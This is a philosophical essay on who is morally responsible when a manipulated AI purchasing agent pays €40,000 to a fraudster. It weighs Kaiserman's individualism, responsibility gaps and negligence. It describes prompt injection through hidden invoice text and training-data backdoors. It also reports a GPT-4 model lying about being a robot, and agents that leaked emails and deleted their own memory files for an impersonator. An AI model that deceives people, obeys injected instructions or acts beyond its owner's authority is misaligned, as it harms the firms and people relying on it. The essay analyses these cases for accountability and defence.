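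Individualism allows one person to cause another person's excuse. Suppose someone spikes a man's drink with a drug that makes him uncontrollably violent, and he injures a bystander. He is not responsible for the injury, because he had no control over what he did. Someone else caused that lack of control, but he would be just as innocent if the drug had got into his glass by accident. Likewise, if the purchasing agent has an excuse, it is because the agent could not refuse or could not have known. (Manipulator-focused accounts disagree, since they make another agent's intention part of the excuse.)

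People naturally think of responsibility as a pie to be divided. A common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy asks people who feel very guilty about an event to draw a pie chart of everyone's responsibility for it. Kaiserman does not dispute that this can help them feel better, but he doubts the assumption that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide.

### One assassin or two

Kaiserman measures responsibility for an outcome along three dimensions:

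- The causal dimension is how much the person's actions contributed to the outcome.
- The agential dimension is how freely the person acted, which for Kaiserman means how sensitive they were to reasons for and against the act. A kleptomaniac who compulsively steals a watch is not responsible for the owner's loss.
- The epistemic dimension concerns whether the person foresaw the outcome or should have foreseen something of the kind. Someone who walks a dog on a bright day is not responsible if lightning kills it.

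Suppose an assassin shoots and kills a victim. Now suppose a second assassin fires at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill. It would be odd to say that the first assassin is less responsible because someone else also committed murder, since he has done exactly what he did in the first case. Yet he would be less responsible if there were a fixed amount of responsibility for the death to divide between them.

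Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about a third case, in which the victim is unusually hardy and only two bullets together can kill him. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is as responsible as if he had acted alone. Any shot needs other conditions to kill, such as a clear line of fire and a victim without a bulletproof vest, and Zimmerman sees no reason why it should matter that one of them is another person's act. Kaiserman replies that when we ask who is responsible, we treat the clear line of fire as background and the second shot as a cause. He concludes that each assassin only contributed to the death and is only partly responsible for it.

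Even on Kaiserman's view, no responsibility passes from one assassin to the other. A gun that went off by itself at the right moment would reduce the first assassin's responsibility by the same amount, without increasing anyone else's.

Some philosophers reject the distinction between causes and background conditions, so the case of the hardy victim does not settle the dispute. The case may also matter less for blame, because neither assassin knew the victim was hardy and each presumably believed his own bullet would kill. Kaiserman distinguishes responsibility for an outcome from the blame a person deserves, which also depends on their duties. For example, a person can be fully responsible for the position of their hand without deserving any blame or praise for it.

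The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formula that gives different results. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on that person's act.

| Case | Zimmerman | Kaiserman | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bullet, which is enough | Fully responsible | Fully responsible | 1 |
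| Two bullets, either of which is enough | Each fully responsible | Each fully responsible | 1/2 each, because the death depends on one shot only if the other is removed |
| Two bullets, both of which are necessary | Each fully responsible | Each partly responsible | 1 each, because the death already depends on both shots |

Kaiserman thinks the intuitions behind this formula come from the pie fallacy. Yet the formula's scores don't add up to a fixed total, as slices of a pie would. If a motion passes by 5 votes to 4, each of the five votes in favour was essential, so each of those voters scores 1 and the total is 5. If it passes by 9 votes to 0, four votes would have to change before any of the others became essential, so each voter scores 1/5 and the total is 1.8.

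### Acting through someone else

The fraudster doesn't make the payment himself, so Kaiserman's bomb cases fit him better than the case of an assassin who fires alongside another. In the first bomb case, someone plants a bomb outside a house and lights the fuse, and the explosion kills the victim. In the second, the fuse goes out, and a passer-by who also hates the victim relights it. The bomber seems less responsible for the death in the second case, as if the passer-by had taken over some of his responsibility. But the bomber also seems less responsible if lightning relights the fuse, even though lightning can't take over responsibility.

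Zimmerman agrees that intervening agents are not special. He tentatively suggests that they reduce the bomber's responsibility because other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control. Kaiserman objects that the death was equally foreseeable in both versions. The bomber could not foresee how it would happen, but a killer who does not know how his gun works is no less responsible for the death. Kaiserman thinks the difference is causal, because once the fuse had gone out, the bomber's act was no longer enough to kill anyone.

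Whether an act makes someone fully responsible for a harm can depend on what we expect other people to do in response. If a reckless driver frightens a passenger into jumping from the car, we hold the driver fully responsible for the passenger's broken leg, because the passenger had no reasonable alternative. An AI agent with a backdoor it cannot resist has no alternative either. The case is less clear for an agent that believes a convincing fake invoice, but paying invoices is its job.

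This makes individualism less strict than it sounds, because the fraudster's responsibility can depend on what the agent could reasonably have done. Kaiserman can reply that such facts matter only as part of the connection between the fraudster's act and the loss. Whether the agent is itself responsible is a separate matter.

Kaiserman uses three versions of the trolley problem to ask how manipulation affects the manipulated person's responsibility. A runaway trolley will kill ten people unless a bystander switches it to a track where it will kill one.

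- In the plain version, nobody planned any of this, and the bystander switches the trolley.
- In the coercion version, a plotter who wants the one person dead sends the trolley towards the ten, knowing what the bystander will do.
- In the hypnosis version, the plotter makes the bystander switch the trolley by hypnotic suggestion, although he would have done so anyway.

Some philosophers say that coercion shifts the bystander's responsibility to the plotter. Kaiserman answers that the coerced bystander acts for the same reason as the bystander in the version without a plotter, where nobody else could take on the responsibility. He is responsible for the death in both versions, although he may deserve praise for saving ten people. A hypnotized bystander is not responsible, because he does not act for a reason.

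Hypnosis can also be partial. Suppose that neither the suggestion nor the thought of the ten people would have been enough on its own to move the bystander, but together they are. The more the hypnosis contributed to his act, the more the plotter contributed to the death, and the less the bystander was responding to reasons. Kaiserman adds this connection to Zimmerman's account. Their degrees of responsibility move in opposite directions because both depend on the strength of the hypnosis, not because responsibility passes between them.

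### The fraudster and the €40,000

In versions A and C, the fraudster acted freely and the agent did what he had planned, so he is fully responsible on all three dimensions, whether or not the agent has an excuse.

*Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman, 2021) describes a similar case. Someone hands a man a gun, assures him that it holds only blanks, and encourages him to fire it at a woman to frighten her. The deceiver knows the gun holds live rounds, and the woman dies. Kaiserman considers the deceiver more to blame than the shooter, but doubts that the shooter is innocent, since he meant to cause her some distress. Criminal law has a doctrine of the "innocent agent" for cases of this kind. The purchasing agent may also be partly to blame if it ignored an obvious warning in the invoice, but that would not reduce the fraudster's blame.

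The fraudster would be less responsible for the loss if his plan had failed and someone else had revived it. Suppose the agent refuses the invoice, and an employee with a grudge against the firm finds it and pays it, like the passer-by who relights the fuse. A software fault that released the refused payment would reduce the fraudster's responsibility in the same way. He would still be to blame for attempting the theft.

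The idea that the manipulator gains responsibility is partly right, because a fraudster may be more to blame when he manipulates an innocent clerk than when he bribes a willing one. He wrongs the innocent clerk as well as the firm, since he secretly changes her loyalties and uses her to steal. (He could wrong an AI agent in this way only if it had interests of its own.) But his additional blame is for wronging the clerk. It isn't transferred from her, since she might never have been to blame for anything.

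### Why the percentages need not add up

Suppose that we could measure responsibility exactly and that the software company running the purchasing service was somewhat careless. The figures below are invented.

| Party | Responsibility if the agent has a full excuse | Responsibility if the agent is partly to blame | Share of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | 100% | 100% | €30,000 |
| AI agent | 0% | 30% | €0 |
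| Software company | 40% | 40% | €10,000 |
| Total | 140% | 170% | €40,000 |

Each percentage measures how close that party comes to being fully responsible, so the column need not add up to 100. Similarly, three students can score 100, 30 and 40 per cent on an exam without taking marks from one another. The compensation, however, must add up to €40,000 for the firm to recover exactly what it lost. If the fraudster disappears and the company has to pay the whole sum, its payment rises by €30,000 but its responsibility remains at 40 per cent.

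People seem able to think in both ways. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues (2020) gave 144 people a story about an oil spill involving three companies. One had made the decisions about installing a faulty rig, another had installed it, and a third owned it. When participants rated each company's blame separately from 0 to 100, the averages were 79, 61 and 46, which add up to 186. The differences between the companies were large, with a company's role accounting for about 31 per cent of the variation the researchers analysed (eta squared = 0.31).

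The same people then had to divide 100 per cent of the blame, and they gave the companies 44, 32 and 22 per cent on average. Their separate ratings, scaled to total 100, are nearly the same at 42, 33 and 25. So when a survey or committee splits blame into percentages, that is poor evidence that anyone thinks the total is fixed, because people may only be ranking the parties in the format they were given.

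### When the manipulator's responsibility is less clear

The fraudster in version B, like someone who poisons a well, can be responsible for harm without knowing whom he will hurt. A vandal who plants documents out of curiosity and hopes nobody will suffer is also responsible for a loss if he knew, or should have known, that the risk was large enough, though he is less to blame than a thief.

The causal dimension is harder to judge in version B, because planted data may work only when combined with clean data, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiment. The fraudster's documents were enough to cause the bias if the clean data counts as background, but they only contributed to it if the clean data counts as a second cause. Kaiserman's background usually consists of what is normal, and it is normal for a developer to use clean data, so the fraudster should probably count as fully responsible.

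Planted documents can also have effects that the fraudster did not intend. Suppose they make the agent dishonest in general, and it hides a safety recall from the firm's staff, one of whom is injured. The injury falls outside the risk he should have foreseen if that risk was "financial loss to a customer", but within it if the risk was "harm from a dishonest agent". Researchers have published evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, so a fraudster skilled enough to poison training data cannot easily claim ignorance. But such effects don't occur reliably, and he might reasonably have thought them very unlikely.

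If the fraudster could not have foreseen the injury and the agent also has an excuse, neither of them is responsible for it, though the fraudster is still to blame for planting the documents. On the pie picture, somebody would have to receive the agent's share of responsibility for the injury, most obviously the fraudster. Under individualism, we can look for other responsible parties, but there may not be any.

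Several manipulators may act without knowing about one another. Suppose that 250 planted documents are enough to install a backdoor in the purchasing agent's model and 100 are not, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments:

- Two fraudsters each plant 250 documents with the same trigger. Either set would have been enough, so each fraudster is fully responsible for the backdoor.
- Three fraudsters each plant 100 documents. No set would have been enough alone, but together they install the backdoor. Zimmerman would hold each fraudster fully responsible, while Kaiserman would hold each partly responsible.

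The three fraudsters may still deserve as much blame as the two, because each intended to steal the money and may have believed that 100 documents would be enough.

If the fraudsters work as a gang, some philosophers would hold the gang responsible and distribute its responsibility among the members. Kaiserman rejects this too. He compares a terrorist who kills for an organisation with one who does not know the organisation has just expelled him. Both do the same thing with the same intention, so membership seems to make no difference to how responsible they are. Responsibility depends instead on each person's own contribution, so someone who knowingly lends the gang a bank account is partly responsible for the theft, to a degree that depends on how much the account contributed to it.

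The manipulator might also be an AI agent. Suppose a criminal instructs one to steal €40,000 from a firm by hiding text in an invoice. The criminal intended the theft and ordered it, so he is as responsible as if he had written the text himself, whether or not the attacking agent can be responsible for anything.

A vaguer instruction makes the case harder. Someone might tell an agent only to "raise money quickly", and the agent might choose fraud. On the pie picture, it seems that the person must be fully responsible if the agent cannot be. On individualism, the person's responsibility depends on whether they should have known that the agent might commit fraud. Someone who had seen it break the law before, or had removed its safeguards, should have known. Someone who gave an honest task to a well-tested assistant might not be responsible at all, especially if a third party had hijacked the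 assistant. That third party would be the manipulator whose plan explains the theft, despite acting through two AI agents.

### How people judge manipulators and their victims

Psychologists have tested whether people blame a manipulated agent less because they blame the manipulator more. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) told 78 people about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village, steal food and kill people. Half read that the government wanted this to happen, and the others read that it had caused the shortage by accident. The workers knew nothing of the government's intentions, so their situation was the same in both versions.

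In a second study, the government always wanted the workers to attack a particular village. They attacked either that village or a different one.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments with 480 people each. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over a table, which kills a man called Cedric. The researchers varied what the tourist and the businessman intended, as well as the method of manipulation. The tourist drops either a nut, so that the businessman chooses to kill Cedric rather than be scalded, or a pill that bypasses the businessman's normal reasoning and makes him want to kill.

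The table gives average ratings, where higher numbers mean more blame or responsibility. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The d values for Murray and Lombrozo are calculated from the averages and spreads they report, and cover the 240 people in each experiment who read that the businessman intended Cedric's death.

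| Experiment | What changes | Manipulated agent | Manipulator | Cohen's d for the manipulated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Shaw, study 1 (78 people) | The government causes the shortage by accident, then on purpose | 5.32, then 4.35 | 5.05, then 6.27 | 0.62 |
| Phillips and Shaw, study 2 (334 people) | The workers attack a different village, then the intended one | 4.27, then 3.89 | 6.01, then 6.05 | 0.22 |
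| Murray and Lombrozo, experiment 6 | The tourist foresees Cedric's death, then intends it | 5.44, then 4.87 | 5.13, then 6.11 | 0.35 |
| Murray and Lombrozo, experiment 7 | The tourist uses the nut, then the pill | 5.42, then 3.63 | 5.90, then 6.50 | 1.17 |

In Study 1, the workers' blame fell by about one point and the government's rose by slightly more, which looks like a transfer. Study 2 does not fit this explanation, because people blamed the workers less when they attacked the intended village but blamed the government equally in both versions.

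Phillips and Shaw then tested the idea that blame is a fixed total, so that more for the manipulator means less for the agent. They called this "conservation of moral responsibility". If it is right, people's harsher view of the manipulator should account for their milder view of the manipulated agent. In a study of 405 people and four stories, their view of the manipulator accounted for almost none of the difference in how they judged the agent. Their judgement that the manipulator *made* the agent act accounted for about two thirds of it. In a final study of 300 people, participants did not think the situation itself had put more pressure on the agent when someone had created it deliberately.

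This is good evidence that people don't reason as if responsibility were divided like a pie, but weaker evidence for the alternative. The 405 participants rated the agent's blame before they rated what the manipulator had made it do, so some may have chosen the second answer to justify the first.

In Murray and Lombrozo's seventh experiment, the businessman's rating fell by 1.79 points while the tourist's rose by only 0.60. This does not refute conservation, because the tourist's rating was already near the scale's maximum of 7. The manipulated person's intentions can also slightly reduce how responsible people hold the manipulator. In the fifth experiment, a tourist who had only wanted to fluster the businessman scored 4.95 if the businessman meant to kill Cedric and 5.43 if he merely foresaw the death.

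Murray and Lombrozo explain both effects by how firmly the outcome depends on each person's intentions. A mob boss who hires a hitman has less control over a killing than one who does it himself, because the hitman might disobey. People may be judging how much control each person had over the death, and when one person has more control, the other often has less. Kaiserman could accept much of this, because control falls under his causal and agential dimensions.

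The results also bear on why manipulation seems to excuse. In the stories where the businessman intended the death, people on average denied his responsibility only if the tourist had bypassed his reasoning. Murray and Lombrozo conclude that this is a problem for manipulation arguments against compatibilism, since ordinary causes in a deterministic universe do not bypass anyone's reasoning. But the results show only what drives people's reactions. An incompatibilist can reply, as Pereboom does, that people have failed to notice what determinism implies.

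A survey also cannot show that the hungry workers really were less to blame when the government wanted the raid. They had the same choices and the same information in both versions, so a philosopher who thinks that only these facts matter can regard the difference in ratings as a mistake. Some patterns in people's judgements do look like mistakes, because few people would defend them as principles. For example, Martin and Cushman (2016) found that people assigned relatively more punishment to someone who freely chose to do the right thing but accidentally caused harm than to someone who was forced to do it.

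Such studies are more useful for predicting how the public might react to a manipulated AI agent, though the prediction is uncertain. Gantman and colleagues asked 164 people about a chairman who approves a business plan and a vice president who carries it out. The plan either harms or helps the environment as a side effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, the chairman's responsibility averaged 73 for the harm and 29 for the benefit (d = 1.65), while the vice president's averaged 64 and 54 (d = 0.33). The researchers take the smaller difference as a sign that people judge those who carry out decisions less in moral terms, though they could not rule out that the chairman's greater power explains it. People might judge the purchasing agent similarly if they see it as carrying out someone else's decision.

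Some of Murray and Lombrozo's stories include robots, but these robots only cause a death without intending it, like the startled dog that replaces the businessman in one version. Reactions to them are therefore weak evidence of how people would judge an agent that compares suppliers and explains its choices. The main ratings also combine answers about causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame, although people may well think that an AI agent caused a loss without being to blame for it. A better test would describe the €40,000 payment, vary only whether the fraudster intended it, and ask separately who caused the loss, who is to blame and who should pay.

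## Do the developer, the deployer and the user still bear moral responsibility?

The fraudster can be fully to blame for the €40,000 without reducing anyone else's blame. Whether the developer, the deployer and the manager are also to blame depends on what each of them did and knew. But many writers on AI doubt that such people have enough control over an AI agent to be responsible for what it does. If these writers are right, the three would not be to blame even if nobody had tampered with the agent, so the fraudster's involvement would not be what excuses them.

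### The responsibility gap

The argument that AI creates responsibility gaps, in the sense that Matthias introduced in 2004, goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.
2. What a learning machine does depends on what it has learned, which its developers and users did not write and cannot fully predict.
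3. So its developers and users are not responsible for the harm it does.
4. The machine is not a responsible agent either.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand. If so, progress in AI may make the problem worse.

The third step does not follow from the second, because people who cannot control each action of an agent can still limit how much damage its worst action could do. A dog's owner cannot predict which visitor it will bite, but she can keep it on a lead. The software company could not predict what its agent would do with one odd invoice, but it chose to let the agent send €40,000 to a new account without anyone's approval.

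Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, accepts that there is a responsibility gap but denies that it is a reason not to develop or use AI. Demirtas argues that how blameworthy people are depends only on facts internal to them, such as what they were aware of and how freely they chose, and not on the consequences of their choices. Since what an AI system does is at most a consequence of somebody's action, nobody is responsible for it. Demirtas adds that older technologies raise the same concern, and that it can still be just to punish people or make them repair the harm.

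A careless company whose agent is manipulated by a fraudster is to blame on both Demirtas's view and Kaiserman's, but for different things. Suppose two software companies give their agents the same reckless permissions, and only one ever meets a fraudster. Demirtas's view implies that they are equally to blame for granting those permissions, because they made the same decision with the same knowledge, but that neither is to blame for a loss. Kaiserman counts causal contribution, so he would hold only the unlucky company responsible for a loss.

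### Start buttons and tools

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, responds to the gap by asking whether a machine will ever act without somebody pressing a start button. He starts with a test that the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The model hired a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had given the model suggestions but had not told it to lie.

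To decide whose act the lie was, Calderonio imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. Normally it builds the intended car, and the person is responsible for the result. One day a part is missing, so the robots improvise a substitute and build a car that differs from the design. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, since they only ran a program that already allowed for such adjustments. But he concedes that it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible for a change she could neither foresee nor control.

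After that concession, the argument still gives a reason to deny that the machine is responsible, but it doesn't show which person is. The manager pressed a button when she gave the purchasing agent its task. So did the software company when it launched the service, and in version C the fraudster's hidden text set off the payment. Nobody disputed that all of them helped to cause the loss. Some agents also run on a schedule. Calderonio could count setting the schedule as pressing the button, but knowing who set it months ago does little to settle who is to blame for today's payment.

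A simpler reply to the gap is that an AI agent is a tool, and people are responsible for what they do with their tools. The South Korean lawyer 이광욱 (Lee Kwang-wook, 2026) argues similarly in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a newspaper column about a recent theft. He says that a company cannot escape responsibility by saying "the AI did it", and that when it adopts an AI agent, it is deciding how much of its own authority to delegate.

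The tool view works well when one person is using the tool. In version C, the manager was using the agent to pay a supplier, and the fraudster was using it to steal. The theft is therefore the fraudster's act, just as a robbery is the act of the thief who took someone else's car to commit it. The remaining question is whether the manager was careless with the agent, like a car owner who left her keys in the car.

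### Foreseeing the kind of attack

Leaving the keys in the car is morally negligent, which means failing to take the care one should have. A person can be negligent without expecting any harm, if a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen that kind of harm and taken a precaution that was not too burdensome.

It is hard to say what counts as the same kind. Nobody would ever be negligent if the software company had to foresee this invoice, from this supplier, with this wording, but everybody would be if it only had to foresee that something might go wrong. A sensible middle course is to define the risk by what a precaution would prevent. For example, if an employee rang the supplier's usual number whenever its bank details changed, the call would catch false details whether they came from hidden text or an ordinary forged letter. It would also stop an agent with a backdoor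 from paying a new account unchecked. To see the need for the call, the company had to know that outsiders can mislead AI agents about payments, but not how they do it.

A deployer that cannot make sure its agent will recognise every false instruction has to limit what the agent can do after following one. Similarly, builders in an earthquake zone have to design buildings that survive earthquakes because they cannot prevent them. Prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and a company might argue that it cannot be to blame for failing to do the impossible, but it can still be to blame for failing to limit what its agent can do.

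A successful attack can be surprising in any single case and still be foreseeable over many attempts. Suppose each injected invoice succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time, the lowest rate in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 39 per cent for 100 attempts, 63 per cent for 200 and 92 per cent for 500. A software company whose customers receive 500 such invoices a year should expect two or three successes.

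At €40,000 each, the expected loss is €100,000 a year. If the agent could pay no more than €1,000 to a new account, the expected loss would fall to €2,500. The real figures will differ, because attackers adapt and attempts are not independent, but the company doesn't need precise figures to see that the limit is worth having.

This standard would not forbid companies to use AI agents, even though every agent can be manipulated. Nobody calls a firm negligent for employing a clerk whom a good forger can fool, but it would be negligent to let a new clerk send any sum to any account without a second signature. Similarly, an agent that only sorts invoices needs few safeguards, while one that pays them needs more. Lee recommends separating permission to view records from permission to change them, and permission to draft a message from permission to send it. He also advises companies to restrict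 where an agent can send data, because telling it to ignore outside instructions is not enough.

### Limits, checks and warnings

The rows of the table differ in what the developer, the deployer and the user did before the payment. In every row, the fraudster is assumed to be fully to blame. The developer is assumed to have taken reasonable care in training the model unless otherwise stated.

| What happened before the payment | Developer | Software company | Manager |
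|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Version C. The company sets no payment limit, although the developer has warned it about hidden instructions. Nobody warns the manager. | Little or no blame | Much to blame | Not to blame |
| 2. Version C. Payments above €5,000 need the manager's approval. She reads the reason for this rule and turns it off to save time. | Little or no blame | Some blame, if one click was enough to turn it off | Much to blame |
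| 3. Version C. The same rule applies, but the manager gets 60 approval requests a day, and none of them mentions that an account is new. | Little or no blame | Much to blame | Little blame |
| 4. Version B. The developer trained the model on documents from strangers without checking them. The company and the manager vet every new supplier, and the fraudster's company passes. | Much to blame | Little or no blame | Not to blame |
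| 5. Version A. The developer screened its data and tested for backdoors. The company phones the supplier about the new account, but the fraudster has taken over the phone line. | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |

Rows 1 and 2 differ in who knew of the danger and could act on it. A warning helps only if the person who receives it can act on it, and the developer's warning in row 1 reached a company that could have set a limit in minutes. In row 3, the approval requests technically gave the manager the decision, but nobody can examine 60 payments a day without knowing what to look for, so the company did not transfer its own duty to her by asking for her approval.

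A warning does not always discharge the duty of the person who gives it, either. If the software company could easily have made a low limit the default setting, it should have done so, and a warning in the manual does not excuse that failure. If the developer had advertised its model as immune to hidden instructions, the developer would be more to blame in row 1, and the company might have a partial excuse, depending on how believable the claim was.

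The details of a payment limit also matter. Under the rule in rows 2 and 3, a fraudster could get the whole €40,000 in eight payments of €5,000 without anyone's approval. A company that thinks even briefly about fraud will probably notice this and add a daily limit.

Data checks are harder to judge. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, and a careful developer could easily miss so few among billions. A developer that searches carefully and finds nothing has therefore not been negligent, whereas the developer in row 4 did not look. The company cannot inspect the developer's training data, but it can limit payments, and a limit works even if nobody finds the backdoor.

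### Owners and outsiders

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had almost none of these safeguards. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer and an owner, who set the agent up and could change its permissions. The agents could run any command on their computers and rewrite their own standing instructions. Outsiders could contact them by email or on Discord, a chat service.

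The agents did most of what outsiders asked if it did not look harmful. One agent gave an outsider who said he was short of time a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but disclosed it when an outsider asked for the whole email.

In another test, an outsider changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent noticed this in their existing channel, because Discord accounts keep the same ID number when the name changes. The outsider then opened a new private channel, where the agent accepted him as its owner and deleted the files holding its memory and instructions.

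An owner could partly have prevented this by including his own ID number in the agent's instructions. This takes almost no effort, so an owner who knows about the risk and doesn't do it is negligent. But an owner who accepts the software's default settings may not know that a display name is enough to deceive the agent. The programmers who chose those settings are better placed to foresee the risk, and one change by them would protect every owner. Shapira and colleagues warn that the remedy is harder to apply when an agent works across several platforms, because the agent may have no reliable ID to check.

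Owners had a great deal of control over their agents when they used it. An agent called Ash named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them used this to pressure Ash into bigger and bigger concessions, until it agreed to leave the server. Ash's owner then said that the server was Ash's and that Ash should remove anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. This is a reason to expect owners to supervise their agents, but an owner can intervene only if he is watching, and the owner whose email set-up Ash wrecked found out afterwards.

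The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, and another refused to alter stored emails although it was technically able to. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded by using a new channel. A deployer that tests its agent briefly and sees it refuse everything has therefore learned little about what a patient attacker could do.

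Shapira and colleagues looked for single examples of failure and did not measure how often failures occur, but their results make certain kinds of attack foreseeable. An owner who now gives an agent similar powers has less excuse for being surprised by such an attack than the owners in the study had. The researchers ask developers and deployers to state, at a minimum, what human oversight exists, what it can achieve and which failures remain possible.

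### How Anthropic divides responsibility

A developer can also state in advance what it expects of everyone involved. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. In the version of January 2026, three kinds of "principal" can give Claude instructions:

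- Anthropic trains Claude and is "ultimately responsible" for it.
- Operators, such as the software company, build Claude into products and services. They must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so they take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms.
- Users, such as the manager, give Claude tasks through those products. By default, Claude should give them slightly less latitude than operators.

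Askell and colleagues compare an operator to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency, where the agency's rules of conduct take precedence over the owner's. The comparison suggests how the developer and the operator can both be at fault. An agency that knows its workers sometimes obey strangers should tell the business owner, and an owner who has been told this should not give such a worker sole charge of the safe. The owner takes on duties by accepting the agency's terms, but the agency still has its own.

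An invoice, like other documents, search results and tool outputs, is a "conversational input", and Claude should treat any instructions in it as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but let its principals' guidance decide what it does. If the purchasing agent runs on Claude and obeys the hidden text in version C, it fails this standard. That alone does not prove that Anthropic was careless, since Askell and colleagues admit that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as intended. The software company therefore has a reason not to rely on the rule as its only protection.

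Askell and colleagues think it is widely accepted that if an operator or user lies to Claude about the context to get its help, "at least part of the responsibility for resulting harm shifts to them". The fraudster in version C is neither an operator nor a user, so this claim doesn't strictly cover him. But the reasoning behind it seems to apply to him at least as well, because he had no right to give the agent instructions.

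The word "shifts" suggests that a fixed amount of responsibility moves from Claude to the liar. We can test this idea with three versions of a request, assuming for the sake of argument that Claude can be responsible. In each, the manager asks Claude to pay a new account and says she has confirmed it with the supplier.

- The manager is lying, and Claude reasonably believes her. She is to blame for the loss, and Claude has an excuse.
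- The manager is sincere, because a skilled impostor answered when she phoned. Claude has exactly the same excuse, but she is not to blame. If Claude's responsibility had moved, it would have had to move to her.
- The manager is lying, and Claude realises this but pays anyway. Claude has no excuse, and she is no less to blame than in the first version.

Claude's excuse depends on what it could reasonably believe, and the manager's blame depends on whether she lied. In the first version, the manager lied and Claude reasonably believed her, so responsibility seems to have passed from Claude to her. Askell and colleagues give most of this explanation when they add that Claude behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible interpretation of the information it has. The passage is therefore right about who is to blame when someone lies, even though no responsibility literally moves from one to the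 other.

Askell and colleagues tell Claude that in grey areas it need not act as "the last line of defense" against misuse, because Anthropic and operators can have safeguards of their own. This is sensible if those safeguards exist, but Claude and an operator could each rely on a check that the other has dropped. Suppose the software company removes its payment limit because it has heard that Claude is good at spotting fraud, while Claude gives a doubtful request the benefit of the doubt because companies usually have limits. The company is to blame, since it knew it had removed the limit and Claude may have had no way to find out.

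### Answering for harm without being at fault

In row 5 of the table, everyone except the fraudster took proper care, and the firm still lost €40,000. Kiener argues that in cases like this there is no gap in responsibility but an abundance of it. He is not thinking of blame. By responsibility he means moral answerability, which is a duty to explain one's conduct to those it has harmed, to acknowledge one's part in the harm and sometimes to apologise. A person has this duty, in his view, if two things are true:

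- The person caused the harm.
- The person had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child. He was driving carefully and could not have avoided the accident, so he is not to blame. But he caused the death, and all drivers have an obligation to guard against accidents, so the parents can demand an answer from him. His answer might be as short as "I did my best, but I failed".

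Kiener borrows an idea from John Gardner to explain why the driver owes the parents this. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but cannot, it remains a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Likewise, the driver's obligation to protect pedestrians still requires something of him after he has failed to protect one. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would add disrespect to the parents' loss.

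Shoemaker disagrees because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. One could also say that the driver owes the parents something out of decency rather than responsibility, but decency alone does not explain why he owes them more than a bystander does. A witness could describe the accident in more detail than the driver and still have nothing to acknowledge or apologise for.

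Kiener then replaces the driver with an autonomous lorry. Engineers wrote its software, a team tested it, officials checked that it met the standards, designers chose when it would alert its user, and somebody used it. He concludes that many people are responsible for harm caused by AI, and that the real difficulty is how to deal with so many responsible people.

His conditions fit the software company in row 5. Its service made the payment, and anyone who handles other people's money has an obligation to guard against fraud. The fraudster caused the loss, but his involvement does not end the company's duty to answer, because fraudsters were what it was supposed to guard against. The company owes the firm an account of what the agent read, which checks took place and why they failed. The manager owes her employer a shorter account. The developer should at least investigate the backdoor and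 tell other customers about it.

These answers would leave some gaps. An explanation from a blameless engineer will not satisfy someone who wants a person to deserve blame for a machine's unpredictable error. Giving the kind of answer Kiener describes also does not return the €40,000, and he distinguishes it from strict liability, under which someone may have to pay however careful they were. If twenty people owe an explanation, each may describe only their own part and leave the firm to work out the rest.

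After the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the company answered for a harm that criminals had planned. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report. In June 2026, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised programming tool. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a job, and interviewed him several times for a company that did not exist. They asked him to download a coding test that contained malware.

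On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they stole $6.3 billion. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies the accusation.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* treats the tool as a warning to other companies. Constantin's account leaves open whether the attackers deceived the tool or simply gave it orders from the engineer's computer. In the second case they used the tool without manipulating it, so manipulation could not serve as an excuse. The distinction matters less for Binance's own responsibility, because limiting the tool's access would have helped in either case.

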